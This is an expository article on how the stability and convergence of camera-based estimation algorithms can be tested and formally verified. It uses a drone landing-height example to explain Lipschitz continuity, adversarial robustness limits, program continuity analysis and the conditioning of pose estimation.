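# Stability and Convergence of Image-Based Algorithms: What Can Be Verified, and How

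## Image-based algorithms and what it means to verify them

An image-based algorithm takes camera images and returns an estimate or a decision. A car may use one to find its distance from the centre of the lane, a drone to estimate its height before landing, and a robot arm to locate the object it is about to grasp. Some of these algorithms are neural networks trained on example images, others are geometric calculations written by a programmer, and many systems combine the two.

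Engineers relying on such an algorithm need to know about its stability and convergence. Stability means that a small change in the image changes the output by no more than a small, stated amount. Convergence matters for algorithms that improve an estimate by repeating a calculation, and means that the repetition reaches an adequate answer in the time available. Verifying an algorithm means showing that it has such properties.

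### From image to command

*Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple vision-based vehicle as a loop of four parts. A camera captures an image, a neural network uses it to estimate the vehicle's state, such as its position, and a controller turns the estimate into a command. The vehicle then moves, which changes the next image. In one example, an aircraft taxis by itself. Its network estimates the cross-track error, which is the sideways distance from the centre line, and the safety requirement is that the true distance never exceeds a fixed limit.

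Many systems have more steps between the image and the estimate:

| Stage | What it produces | Learned or geometric | Does it repeat within one frame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | A grid of pixel values | A physical device that geometry describes | No |
| Detector | Image positions of marks, corners or objects | Either | No |
| First pose estimate | A rough position and orientation | Usually geometric | Usually not |
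| Refinement loop | A better position and orientation | Usually geometric | Yes, until a stopping test is met |
| Controller | A steering, thrust or braking command | Usually a hand-written control law | No |

The detector searches the pixel grid for features that later stages can measure. A hand-written detector might look for corners, where brightness changes sharply in two directions. A neural network can output the same image positions, or it can skip the intermediate steps and output the vehicle's position directly, as in the taxiing aircraft. When no steps are skipped, geometric formulas convert the image positions into a pose, the position and orientation of the camera or of an object.

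The first pose is often rough because every detected position has some error. The refinement loop then computes where the detected points would appear if the pose were exactly right, compares those positions with the detected ones, and adjusts the pose to reduce the mismatch. It repeats these steps until the mismatch or the last adjustment falls below a threshold.

Repetition also happens from one frame to the next. Robots that explore unknown places often use simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), which builds a map and tracks the robot's place in it, updating both as sensor data arrive. In *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots*, Fisher, Cardoso and colleagues (2021) treat this kind of state estimation separately from learned perception because the two call for different methods. For state estimation, they list formal models that engineers derive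 from the underlying physics or software. For neural networks, they list formal proofs, software testing and statistical evaluation, and warn that the proofs take a lot of computation because the networks are so large.

### Two marks seen from above

A very small system is enough to show both properties at work. Suppose a drone's camera looks straight down at two marks that lie 2 m apart on a landing pad. The camera's focal length, expressed in pixels, is 500. By similar triangles, the separation *s* of the marks in the image relates to the focal length as their real separation relates to the height *h*:

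*s* / 500 = 2 / *h*, and so *h* = 1000 / *s* metres.

A separation of 100 pixels means a height of 10 m, and 200 pixels means 5 m. The detector measures *s*, the formula converts it to *h*, and the controller uses *h* to set the rate of descent.

How much a small change in the image affects *h* depends on both the formula and the detector. If a shadow shifts one detected mark so that *s* drops from 100 to 99 pixels, the formula gives a height of about 10.10 m instead of 10 m, which is probably harmless. But the detector determines how much *s* changes when the image changes slightly. If a change in the light makes a neural network mistake a scratch on the pad for one of the marks, *s* might drop from 100 to 60 pixels, and the drone would compute a height of 16.7 m.

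The other question is whether the answer is ready before the next frame. With only two marks and a level camera, one division gives the height. With hundreds of points and an unknown tilt there is usually no such shortcut, and the software has to correct a guess. The same can be done for the two marks. Start from a guess of 8 m, at which the marks would appear 125 pixels apart. The measured separation is 100 pixels, so the guess is too low. One possible rule is to raise the guess by 5 cm for every pixel of excess, and to lower it by 5 cm for every pixel of shortfall:

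new *h* = *h* + 0.05 × (1000 / *h* − *s*).

The guesses are then 8, 9.25, 9.66, 9.83, 9.92 and 9.96, so five corrections bring the height within 5 cm of the right answer. A camera that takes 30 frames a second leaves about 33 milliseconds for all of this. If the loop needs longer, the controller has to act on an old height or an unfinished one.

### Testing and proof

*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) informally defines verification as determining whether a system meets a set of requirements. This definition covers tests and simulation as well as mathematical proof. The paper also states that autonomous systems meet too many different situations for exhaustive testing to be the main method. For example, even a greyscale camera image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 brightness levels, can take 256 to the power of 10,000 different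 forms, a number with about 24,000 digits.

Confirming some safety requirements through real-world trials would also mean keeping unverified vehicles on the road for a long time to collect enough driving data. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a vehicle have fewer than one accident per million hours on major highways in daylight.

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) compares five methods of verification. Model checking explores every possible execution of a system described in logic. In theorem proving, a person builds a proof and a computer checks it. Static analysis examines program code without running it, runtime verification watches the system while it operates, and testing observes a sample of runs. The paper distinguishes these methods by exhaustiveness, meaning coverage of the whole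 range of behaviour over all possible inputs. Unlike testing, an exhaustive method can show that a bad behaviour never occurs.

The drone example shows the difference on a small scale. Take the claim that the computed height stays within 10 cm of 10 m whenever *s* is within one pixel of 100. The claim is false, because 99 pixels gives 10.101 m, but a tester who tries only 99.5, 100, 100.5 and 101 pixels will miss the error. Anyone who attempts a proof will find it immediately, because 1000/*s* falls steadily as *s* grows, so the extreme heights are at the two ends of the range, 99 and 101 pixels. With the allowance widened to 10.2 cm, the claim is true, and calculating the heights at those two ends proves it for the infinitely many values of *s* in the range.

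The correction rule has a more serious fault. In trials at 8, 10 and 12 m, it settles from first guesses that are 2 m off. But at a true height of 4 m, a first guess of 4.1 m leads to 3.80 m, then 4.47 m, then 3.16 m, each further from the true height than the last. Tests that went no lower than 8 m would not reveal this fault, and it would first appear near the end of the drone's descent.

A sound verifier reports "proved" only when the property holds for every input in the stated set. It may still fail to prove a true property. Such tools commonly calculate with ranges somewhat wider than the real ones, and the wider ranges can include violations that never happen. The verifier then returns "unknown" or a false alarm, which takes up an engineer's time but does not certify a faulty system. Not every automatic checker is sound. Fisher and colleagues note that static analysers can miss errors,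 which can create unjustified trust in the software.

Even a sound proof covers only the description of the system given to the tool. If the marks on the pad are actually 1.9 m apart, the proof about 1000/*s* remains correct, but every reported height is about 5% too high. This is a good reason to keep testing alongside proof. In their overview of inspection robots, Fisher and colleagues describe a study of a robot that hands objects to a person. Simulation revealed that the robot sometimes dropped the object, and experiments with users revealed wrongly negative sensor readings. The researchers used such findings to refine the formal model.

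### The missing specification

A proof needs a specification, which is an exact statement of what is to be proved. The height formula is easy to specify: *h* times *s* must equal 1000, within a stated rounding error. Specifying the correction loop takes a little longer, but an engineer can still do it. The loop must come within 5 cm of 1000/*s*, in no more than a given number of corrections, for every height and every first guess in a given range.

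The detector is different because it should return the positions of the two marks whenever the image shows them, and nobody can define in terms of pixel values which images show a painted mark, or a runway, in every light, weather and state of wear. Anyone with such a definition would already have a perfect detector and wouldn't need to train a network.

Mitra and colleagues make the same point about lane markings. They consider it unrealistic to formally specify the markings by pixel colours, but easy to require that the estimated distance from the lane centre be close to the true distance. Because the true distance is a physical quantity that is not in the network's input, a tool that analyses the network alone cannot check this requirement. Engineers have to compare the estimates with known positions, which are cheap to obtain in simulation and more expensive in instrumented trials on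 real vehicles.

One way around the problem is to require only that the output for a given image hardly change when the image changes slightly. This does not require defining a runway, but a network that is consistently wrong also satisfies it. Another way is to model the camera and the scene mathematically, so that each position of the vehicle determines both the image and the correct answer. The proof then holds only for scenes that resemble the model.

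Closeness to the truth may also be the wrong thing to specify. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) point out that mistaking a give-way sign for a stop sign may matter far less than mistaking it for a 30 mph sign, although each counts as one misclassification. They also describe a system that detects a person in a picture on the side of a moving bus and wrongly concludes that a pedestrian is crossing the road. That mistake lies partly in the detector and partly in the reasoning that follows it. Leahy and colleagues see this as a general difficulty, because a rule such as stopping at least ten feet from a pedestrian involves perceiving, deciding and acting, and each needs its own kind of requirement. Verification within one of these levels may be feasible, but extending the result to the next is hard.

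### Perception in the verification roadmaps, 2020 to 2026

Researchers who plan the future of verification at first treated unclear requirements as a problem for autonomous systems in general, rather than for vision in particular. In January 2020, Fisher and colleagues asked how anyone can verify a system without knowing what is expected of it. They traced the problem to the human role that the software takes over. Regulations assume that a trained pilot or driver will behave professionally, but no requirement spells out what that means. Their list of open research questions included machine learning but had no separate entry for cameras. That October, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) also called the lack of clear, usable requirements for new kinds of autonomous system a significant bottleneck in *Assured Autonomy*.

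*Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) had given a more specific account of vision in June. According to the paper, earlier proofs about deep image networks concentrated on adversarial robustness, or resistance to deliberately altered images. Many properties that matter on the road extend over time, such as object permanence (a cyclist who passes behind a van still exists). The tools then available for vehicle dynamics handled time well, but typically with only a few variables. Tools built for networks accepted large inputs but ignored time.

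Five years later, much of this gap remained. Leahy and colleagues had deliberately left the verification of AI to others. Mitra and colleagues addressed perception directly and reported that most realistic modern networks are too large to verify formally. Many of the techniques in their survey still treat each frame on its own. The survey covers only systems that perceive through neural networks, so it offers little on hand-written detectors or refinement loops. At the end of 2025, *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* gave another reason why existing tools do not apply directly to camera images, which is that complex scenes have no formula for calculating the image from the vehicle's state.

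The June 2026 report by Farrell and colleagues names the verification of vision-based perception as a particular focus for the coming years. It also calls for new specification languages that can express what it means for a whole vision pipeline to be correct, including pipelines that are right only with some probability and only on data similar to their training data. The report places languages for specifying individual components 10 to 20 years away. Its evidence on vision is weaker than this emphasis suggests, since the discussions took place at a workshop in June 2024 and the report rates machine learning as "not central" in eight of its eleven case studies.

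## What stability means and where it must fail

In the drone example, the height formula was stable near 10 m, but a detector that misidentified a scratch as a painted mark was not. Proving such claims requires an exact definition of stability, and several are in use.

### From continuity to local robustness

Write *f* for the algorithm, *d*(*x*, *y*) for the distance between two images, and *D* for the distance between two outputs. The algorithm is continuous at an image *x* if, for every output allowance δ above zero, there is a radius ε above zero such that

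*D*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)) ≤ δ whenever *d*(*x*, *y*) ≤ ε.

An algorithm is continuous if sufficiently small image changes keep the output change below any chosen limit. The definition does not fix how small they have to be. Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman (2012), in *Continuity and Robustness of Programs*, give the example of a program that computes *e* to the power *x*, which is continuous although it hugely amplifies input errors. They also note that continuity is trivial for whole-number inputs, because the only arbitrarily small change to a whole number is no change. Cameras deliver whole-number grey levels, so every algorithm that reads a raw image is continuous in this sense, however badly it performs.

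Lipschitz continuity adds a rate. The Lipschitz constant over a region is the smallest number *K* for which

*D*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)) ≤ *K* × *d*(*x*, *y*)

holds for every pair of inputs in the region. Take the formula *h* = 1000/*s*, with the separation *s* as its input. Between 99 and 101 pixels, *K* is about 0.102 metres per pixel, which is the slope at the 99-pixel end. Between 50 and 200 pixels it is 0.4. Over all positive separations there is no finite constant, because the computed height grows without limit as the marks merge.

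Local robustness concerns the surroundings of one image *v*. An algorithm is locally robust at *v*, with radius ε and output allowance δ, if

*D*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*v*)) ≤ δ for every *x* with *d*(*x*, *v*) ≤ ε.

If a Lipschitz constant *K* holds throughout that radius, local robustness follows with δ = *K*ε. A classifier assigns each image to one of several classes. For classifiers, *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses a version without the allowance δ, which requires every image within ε of *v* to receive the same class as *v*. An image within ε that receives a different class is an adversarial example.

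A yes/no decision, such as whether the drone is low enough to begin landing, cannot have an allowance either. Wu (2020), in *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, uses the term maximum safe radius for the distance the input can move before the answer flips. If the decision compares a score with a limit, and the score is *m* away from the limit, an input change smaller than *m*/*K* cannot flip the answer.

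Suppose landing begins below 5 m, which corresponds to 200 pixels, and the drone measures 190 pixels, or 5.26 m. The margin is 0.263 m and *K* on this stretch is 0.0277 metres per pixel, so the guaranteed radius is 0.263 / 0.0277 = 9.5 pixels. The true radius is 10 pixels. The guaranteed radius is smaller because it assumes the steepest slope all the way to the limit.

### Which changes count as small

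All these definitions depend on *d*, and people measure the distance between images in several ways. The maximum distance is the largest change in any one pixel. The Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the Hamming distance is the number of pixels that change. Take an image of 100 by 100 pixels whose left half has grey level 50 and whose right half has grey level 200:

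| Change to the image | Maximum distance | Euclidean distance | Hamming distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel brightens by 10 levels | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| The edge moves sideways by one pixel | 150 | 1,500 | 100 |
| One dark pixel rises to level 200 | 150 | 150 | 1 |

The brightening is the smallest of these changes by the first measure and the largest by the last. A network can therefore be stable by one measure and fragile by another. Wu gives an example in which a network classifies a "go right or straight" sign as "go left or straight" after one pixel is changed, the smallest possible change in Hamming distance.

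A perturbation set defined by distance can also include the wrong images. In *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018) compare two altered versions of a handwritten digit. In maximum distance, the brightened version lies 17.16 from the original and a version with random noise lies 16.02 from it. Any radius that includes the brightened digit therefore includes the noisy one too, although the noisy digit's correct label is less clear. Kouvaros and Lomuscio instead build the perturbation set from transformations, so that it contains only images those transformations can produce. For example, a classifier is robust at *v* to sideways shifts of up to two pixels if it gives every image produced by such a shift the same label as *v*.

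The direction of the likely errors also matters. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) shows three data points at the same distance from the boundary between two classes. The expected errors around each point form an ellipse, which is oriented differently for each point. Errors often cross the boundary when they point towards it, but seldom when they run alongside it.

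*Abstract Lipschitz Continuity* (Campion, Mastroeni and colleagues, 2026) measures distances between properties of the data rather than between the data themselves. One example is a simple malware detector that counts how often a suspicious pattern occurs in a file and reports only which band of ten the count falls in. Reordering the bytes must leave the report unchanged, and altering a few bytes may change it only in proportion. The property has to suit the task. File length would not work here, because two files of equal length can contain the pattern very different numbers of times. For a camera, the property might be the image apart from its overall brightness. A detector that met the definition would then have to give exactly the same output in brighter light.

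### Accuracy, control and training

An algorithm that reports 10 m for every image has a Lipschitz constant of zero. It is perfectly stable, but a drone that relies on it will crash. Stability is about how much outputs differ from each other, while accuracy is about how much they differ from the truth. Together, they can bound the error across a whole perturbation set. If the estimate for one test image is within 20 cm of the true height, the estimate changes by at most the allowance of 10 cm across the set, and the true height is the same for every image in it, then the error is at most 30 cm for every image.

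Control engineers also call a vehicle stable if it returns to its course after a disturbance. A drone with a stable height estimate can still rise and fall in growing swings if its controller overcorrects. In machine learning, a training procedure is stable if leaving one example out of the training data hardly changes the network it produces. The stability of an image-based algorithm instead concerns how the output of a single, already trained network changes from one image to another.

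Sometimes the difficulty lies in the problem, not the algorithm. By Jacques Hadamard's test, a problem is well-posed if it has exactly one solution and that solution changes continuously with the data. (A well-posed problem can still amplify errors badly; the condition number measures by how much.) Many imaging problems fail this test. A photograph of two marks on a pad could show a small pad nearby or a large one far away, so software cannot determine the height without the real distance between the marks.

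*Learned reconstruction methods with convergence guarantees* (Mukherjee, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2022) describes regularisation, the usual remedy for instability in fields such as medical scanning. Regularisation stabilises the answer by adding prior knowledge, such as a preference for smooth images. If that knowledge is wrong for the scene, the answer can be stable but still wrong.

### Why every classifier has a boundary

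Izza and Marques-Silva prove that, for real-valued inputs, a classifier that gives at least two different answers cannot be locally robust at every image, however small the radius. If one photograph is gradually blended into another that the classifier labels differently, the answer must change somewhere along the way, and the classifier is not robust at that point.

A classifier that labels one photograph "runway" and another "no runway" cannot be robust at every image with a radius of 2 grey levels. Pixel values span 255 levels, so 128 steps are enough to blend the first photograph into the second without changing any pixel by more than 2 levels per step. The label must change at some step, and the classifier is not robust at the image just before it. A smaller radius requires more steps but gives the same result, down to one grey level, the smallest possible change in a digital image.

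The argument works only if the input space is connected, meaning that it does not fall into separate pieces. If a camera could only produce two widely separated groups of images, a classifier could be stable on both. A camera will never produce most half-blended photographs, but it can still produce images between two classes because real scenes change gradually. For example, as fog thickens, a runway passes through every stage from clear to invisible.

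An algorithm that returns a number can change its output gradually along the blend, but its stability is still limited. If it reports 5 m for the first photograph and 15 m for the last, at least one of the 128 steps must change the output by at least 10/128 m, or nearly 8 cm. At a radius of 2 grey levels, no smaller allowance can hold for every image.

Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that nobody can certify robustness, and that every finding that a network is robust in VNN-COMP, a competition for tools that check neural networks, is wrong. They illustrate this with a single-input classifier that labels all five of its training points correctly. Its answer switches at about 0.6946, which is 0.0054 from the training point at 0.7. Someone who checked only the training points would call the classifier robust for any radius below 0.0054, even though arbitrarily small changes to an input at the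 switching point can change the answer.

This rules out a certificate that covers every input, but it does not refute a claim about a specific input. The classifier is robust at 0.7 for any radius below 0.0054. Engineers can therefore ask for a margin around the inputs that matter, for example that every photograph in a set of runway approaches keep its label when the brightness changes by up to 10 levels. They can use neural network verifiers to try to prove such claims. Izza and Marques-Silva object that if people knew all the inputs in advance, they would not need a learned model. The objection is fair, since the set will not include the images from the next flight.

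The classifier can also output "don't know" near a boundary. The drone could report "above 5 m" up to 195 pixels, "below 5 m" from 205 pixels, and "don't know" in between. A change of less than 10 pixels then cannot turn one definite answer into the other, though it can still turn either into "don't know".

*Playing it Safe* (2019) proposes abstention for safety-critical uses in which a wrong answer is worse than no answer. Its method trains the classifier and the abstention region together. In experiments, this worked better than abstaining within a fixed margin of the boundary, and the resulting classifiers usually abstained on pure noise. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) proves that classifiers that are allowed to abstain can be robust, but warns that a high abstention rate means abstaining on ordinary images too. The vehicle also needs something safe to do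 while it has no answer, such as hovering, which is possible for a drone but not for an aircraft on final approach.

### A jump in hand-written code

Hand-written detectors have boundaries too. Suppose a detector treats every pixel with a grey level of 128 or more as bright, and locates a mark by averaging the positions of the bright pixels. This average is the centroid. In one row of the image, ten bright pixels at positions 0 to 9 give

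(0 + 1 + … + 9) / 10 = 4.5.

At position 40, a patch of wet concrete has a grey level of 127. A little more sun raises it to 129, above the threshold, and the centroid becomes (45 + 40) / 11, or about 7.7. A change of two grey levels in one pixel has moved the centroid by 3.2 pixels. If the centroid of the other mark stays at 104.5, the separation falls from 100 to 96.8 pixels and the computed height rises from 10 m to 10.33 m. The jump depends on the stray pixel's position, and at position 1000 it would have been about 90 pixels.

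A programmer can soften the threshold by giving each pixel a weight that rises steadily from 0 at level 118 to 1 at level 138. If all ten pixels of the mark are brighter than 138, the same change in the stray pixel moves the centroid only from 6.03 to 6.35. However, the estimate is less accurate, because the concrete now shifts it by 1.5 pixels even before the sun comes out.

*Robustness analysis of finite precision implementations* (2013) cites a jump like this in the software of an F-22 fighter, which almost crashed in 2007 after crossing the international date line because of a discontinuity in how the software handled dates. The paper is mainly about a subtler trigger, the rounding of numbers by computers. A rounded value can fall on one side of a test when the exact value falls on the other, so the program takes the wrong branch. The paper's analysis computes a bound on the resulting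 error.

### Proving that a program is continuous

*Continuity Analysis of Programs* (Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman, 2010) presents an automatic analysis for deciding whether a program computes a continuous function. It challenged the long-held view among computer scientists that software is inherently discontinuous because most programs contain branches. Its intended uses include controllers that process slightly unreliable sensor data.

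A branch does not break a program's continuity if its two sides agree wherever a tiny change in the input can switch between them. In their 2012 article, Chaudhuri and colleagues illustrate this with a program that replaces *x* by *x*/2 if *x* is above 2, and by −5*x* + 11 otherwise. The test can flip only at *x* = 2, where both sides give 1, so the graph has a corner but no gap. Their analysis finds the values at which a test can flip and uses an automatic theorem prover to check that the two sides agree there. The same reasoning applies to bubble sort, which swaps two neighbouring numbers if they are in the wrong order. The test can flip only where the numbers are equal, and swapping equal numbers changes nothing.

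For a loop, the analysis proves that one pass is continuous and extends the result to any number of passes by induction. But a slightly different input may make the loop stop earlier or later, so the rule also requires that one more pass would change nothing wherever the stopping test can flip. A refinement loop that stops when its last correction falls below 5 cm does not meet this condition, because one more pass would still move the estimate by a centimetre or more. Its output does have small jumps, even if they are harmless in practice.

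Some loops are continuous only when several passes are treated as one. Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest routes through a network, may process junctions that are equally far from the start in any order. A small change in the data can change that order, but the order doesn't affect the result once the algorithm has processed them all. Programmers sometimes have to mark such groups of passes by hand.

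To obtain a Lipschitz constant, the analysis also bounds the slope along every path through the program. In the example with the corner, the slopes are 1/2 and −5, so the constant is 5. Slope bounds are enough only if the program is continuous, because its output can jump at a threshold between two pieces that both have slope 0. In *Proving Programs Robust*, Chaudhuri, Gulwani and colleagues track these bounds in a matrix with one entry for each pair of variables. They multiply the matrices of consecutive steps, as in the chain rule, and keep the larger entry wherever branches meet.

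Chaudhuri and colleagues tested the system on 13 standard algorithms known to be continuous. The system proved 11 continuous, including merge sort and Dijkstra's algorithm, but failed on quicksort. It found the best possible Lipschitz constant for 9 of the 11. For the Bellman–Ford shortest-path algorithm, it gave *N*² when the true constant is *N*, the number of links in the network.

*Proving Programs Robust* also includes a test from computer vision, a program called Bodytrack that follows a moving person on video. One of its routines samples points inside the projected outline of a body part and calculates what share of them miss the person, using a map in which every pixel is either 0 or 1. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved this routine robust, but they did not prove the same for a loop in the particle filter, the part that updates the tracking estimate. The proof for the routine guarantees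 little about the camera image, because it begins after an earlier step has reduced the image to zeros and ones. If distance is measured by the largest change in any pixel, flipping a single pixel of the map is a change of 1. The routine computes an average, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, and the bound therefore allows the score to change by as much as 1, which is its full range.

The centroid detector fails the branch condition because, at a grey level of exactly 128, one branch includes the pixel in the average and the other does not. The program is discontinuous when brightness varies continuously, so a better theorem prover would not help. With whole-number grey levels, it has a finite Lipschitz constant, but that constant grows with the width of the image.

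Choosing a best match causes the same problem. Chaudhuri and colleagues observe that the length of the shortest route changes at most in proportion to changes in the link lengths, but the route itself can change completely. A detector that searches an image for the patch most like a template has this weakness. Suppose the best patch, at position 12, has a mismatch score of 50.0, and the runner-up, at position 80, scores 50.1. A flicker that adds 0.2 to the first score raises the lowest mismatch by only 0.1 but moves the reported position by 68 pixels.

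Lee, Rival and Yang (2022), in *Smoothness Analysis for Probabilistic Programs with Application to Optimised Variational Inference*, found that the 2010 and 2012 analyses are both unsound in several respects. For example, the 2012 rules define continuity for one input at a time and assume that it is preserved when one program's output becomes another's input. A standard counterexample is *xy*/(*x*² + *y*²), with the value 0 when both inputs are 0. This function is continuous in each input separately, but if an earlier step sets both inputs to the same number *t*, the result is 1/2 for every *t* except 0, where it drops to 0.

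Lee and colleagues do not claim that the faults are hard to fix, and there are independent mathematical arguments that sorting and shortest-route lengths are continuous. For an unfamiliar program, though, a "proved" verdict from the original rules is not enough. Campion and colleagues have since generalised the 2012 rules to properties of data, stated explicitly what must hold when one program step follows another, and proved their own rules sound.

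A simple check on each frame can give a local guarantee for the centroid detector. If no pixel has a grey level from 126 to 129, changing each pixel by up to 2 levels cannot move any pixel across the threshold, so the centroid does not move. The frame with wet concrete at level 127 fails this check, so the detector could abstain on it.

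## When the geometry itself amplifies small errors

The jump in the centroid detector came from its code, and a softer threshold reduced it. The height formula *h* = 1000/*s* has no such fault. It is smooth, and a single division computes it almost exactly. Its slope is

*dh*/*ds* = −1000/*s*².

A one-pixel error shifts the height estimate by about 0.1 m at a height of 10 m, but by about 10 m at 100 m, where the marks are only 10 pixels apart.

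The size of this slope is the problem's condition number, the change in the exact solution per unit of change in the data. It does not depend on the algorithm, because every program that returns the exact height for a given separation has the same sensitivity. Reducing the error at 100 m therefore requires better data rather than better code. With marks 20 m apart instead of 2 m, a one-pixel error changes the computed height by 1 m at that height. Averaging 100 measurements of the original marks has about the same effect, if their errors are independent and average out to zero.

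The figure also depends on whether the specification expresses error in relative or absolute terms. A 1% error in *s* always causes an error of about 1% in *h*, so the relative error is no larger at 100 m than at 10 m. But a drone that has to stay a fixed distance above a roof needs the absolute figure.

### Weak directions

A full pose has six unknowns, three for position and three for orientation. The refinement loop usually minimises the sum of the squared mismatches between detected and predicted points, a method called least squares. The conditioning then depends on how far the predicted points move when the pose changes. Write *J* for the matrix of these rates for one point, and *W* for a weight that is larger for more precise measurements. The curvature matrix is the average over all points:

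*H* = average of *J*ᵀ*WJ*.

The eigenvectors of *H* are six perpendicular directions of pose change, each with an eigenvalue λ. For a small pose change along an eigenvector, λ is the average squared movement of the image points, weighted by *W*, per squared unit of pose change. A direction with a small λ is weakly observable, meaning that the pose can change considerably along it with hardly any visible effect.

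Suppose the pad has a third mark midway between the other two, and the drone hovers at 10 m with an unknown tilt. Moving 10 cm sideways shifts all three marks by 5 pixels. Tilting the camera by 0.01 radians, or about half a degree, shifts the middle mark by 5 pixels and the outer marks by about 5.05. If the drone moves and tilts so that these shifts oppose each other, no mark moves by more than about 0.05 pixels. A detector with an error of half a pixel cannot distinguish the new pose from the original.

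Each mismatch *r* affects the estimate through the product *J*ᵀ*Wr*, called its score. Near the solution, least squares divides the component of the average score along each direction by that direction's eigenvalue, so a given score has a hundred times the effect if λ is a hundred times smaller. The two-mark example has only one unknown, which makes this easy to check:

| True height | *J*, pixels per metre | λ = *J*² | Score of a 1-pixel error | Height error = score / λ |
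|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 10 | 100 | 10 | 0.1 m |
| 100 m | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 m |

(The table omits minus signs.) The eigenvalue falls by a factor of 10,000, but the height error grows only by a factor of 100 because the score of a one-pixel error also shrinks.

*The Geometric Observability Index* (Feng, Kao and Yu, 2026) proves that under Gaussian noise *H* equals the Fisher information, which measures how much information one measurement gives about the unknowns. By the Cramér–Rao bound, an unbiased estimator (one that is right on average) that uses *n* independent measurements therefore has a variance of at least 1/(*n*λ) along a direction with eigenvalue λ. For one measurement at 100 m with a typical error of one pixel, this means a typical height error of at least 10 m. An algorithm can have a smaller error only if it accepts bias, as one that always reports the same height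 does, or uses other information, such as a barometer reading.

### How far one measurement moves the pose

The index that gives the paper its name is the size of the pose change that a single measurement causes. If ψᵢ is the component of the measurement's score along direction *i*, then

index² = sum of (ψᵢ/λᵢ)² over all directions with λᵢ above zero.

A moderate mismatch along a weak direction can therefore shift the pose more than a large mismatch along a strong one. Feng and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, the index gives how far the pose would shift if the measurement were left out. In their simulations, the index had a correlation of 1.00 with the actual shifts, as it should in a correct implementation. Without the division by λ, the size of the score had a correlation of only 0.39 when the errors were all of similar size.

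The same analysis explains why distant scenes are difficult. A sideways move of 10 cm shifts a point 10 m away by 5 pixels in the drone's camera, but a point 100 m away by half a pixel. This apparent shift is called parallax. *H* contains the squares of the pixel shifts per unit of motion, so the information about translation falls with the square of parallax. Rotation shifts near and far points about equally, so its eigenvalues do not shrink in this way. When Feng and colleagues simulated increasingly deep scenes, the smallest eigenvalue fell in proportion to parallax to the power 1.98, close to the predicted square.

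That law assumes the points fill the same part of the view at every distance. Estimating height from two fixed marks is worse, because the marks also get closer together in the image as the drone climbs. The information then falls as the inverse fourth power of height.

### A bound on the error, and its conditions

Feng and colleagues also prove a stability radius. With high probability, the pose error from *n* points is at most a constant times

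σ / √(*n*λ),

where σ is the noise level and λ the smallest eigenvalue above zero. By the parallax law, a scene ten times as deep has a λ a hundred times smaller. The error is then ten times as large, unless the camera finds a hundred times as many points.

The proof needs several assumptions:

- The noise averages to zero, rarely takes extreme values and does not depend on the positions of the points.
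- The points are independent samples from one distribution.
- The predicted image positions change smoothly with the pose.
- No single point carries more than a fixed multiple of the average information in any direction.
- There are enough points, and the number required can grow as 1/λ³.

The last condition can multiply the required number of points by a million for the scene ten times as deep. The theorem also gives no numerical values for its constants, so it shows how the error scales but does not certify a limit in metres. It covers only a solution close to the true pose, which the proof obtains from the Newton–Kantorovich theorem. A loop that starts far away may settle elsewhere.

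In simulations, the error fell as *n* to the power −0.54 and λ to the power −0.52, close to the predicted −0.5. On real recordings, the assumption that no single point dominates usually held, but in a few frames one point supplied about 90% of the information in some direction.

### Which measurements to discard

Most systems discard measurements with large residuals, the mismatches that remain after fitting. The usual test, called chi-square, compares each squared residual with the expected noise. If some measurements move the pose far more than others, it seems sensible to discard the most influential ones instead. Feng and colleagues prove that the two approaches are closely related, because dividing a measurement's influence by the influence that ordinary noise would have at the same place gives exactly the chi-square statistic.

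They compared the tests on five indoor recordings from the TUM collection, four of them with people walking around, and two street recordings from the KITTI collection. Each trial placed points in space using one frame and estimated the camera's pose in a later frame. Both methods started from the same robust estimate and repeatedly removed the worst-ranked points, differing only in how they ranked them. The table gives median position errors for four of the seven recordings. Its second column gives the condition number of the matrix *H*, which here means the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue.

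| Recording | Condition number of *H* | Ranking by residual | Ranking by influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TUM, people sitting | about 100 | 0.5 cm | 0.5 cm |
| TUM, people walking (half-sphere camera path) | about 100 | 1.6 cm | 1.7 cm |
| KITTI 07, city | about 10,000 | 2.3 cm | 2.5 cm |
| KITTI 04, highway | about 10,000 | 6.5 cm | 8.7 cm |

Indoors, neither ranking had a practical advantage. On the highway, ranking by influence gave the better estimate in only 30% of frames, and its error exceeded 24 cm in one frame in ten, compared with 14 cm for ranking by residuals. The likely reason is that a correct measurement can be influential because it is one of the few that carry information about a weak direction, so discarding it weakens that direction further.

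The KITTI result supports this explanation but does not rule out others. In the theory, noise occurs only in the image, but the distances to the street points came from stereo cameras, whose depth errors grow with the square of distance. Feng and colleagues did not check which points the influence ranking had removed. Also, within each recording, the frames with worse conditioning did not show a larger deficit.

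The residual test can also miss a false measurement, because one with enough influence pulls the pose towards itself and shrinks its own residual until it passes. The index still helps identify which measurement caused a sudden jump, and the vehicle can use a low λ as a warning that its position has become unreliable. The threshold for that warning depends on the units, because λ for translation is a million times smaller in millimetres than in metres.

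### Scenes that leave the pose undetermined

When an eigenvalue reaches zero, more measurements of the same kind no longer help. This can happen when software compares two photographs of a scene to work out how the camera moved between them. The software can recover the rotation and the direction of travel, but not the distance, because the size of the scene is unknown.

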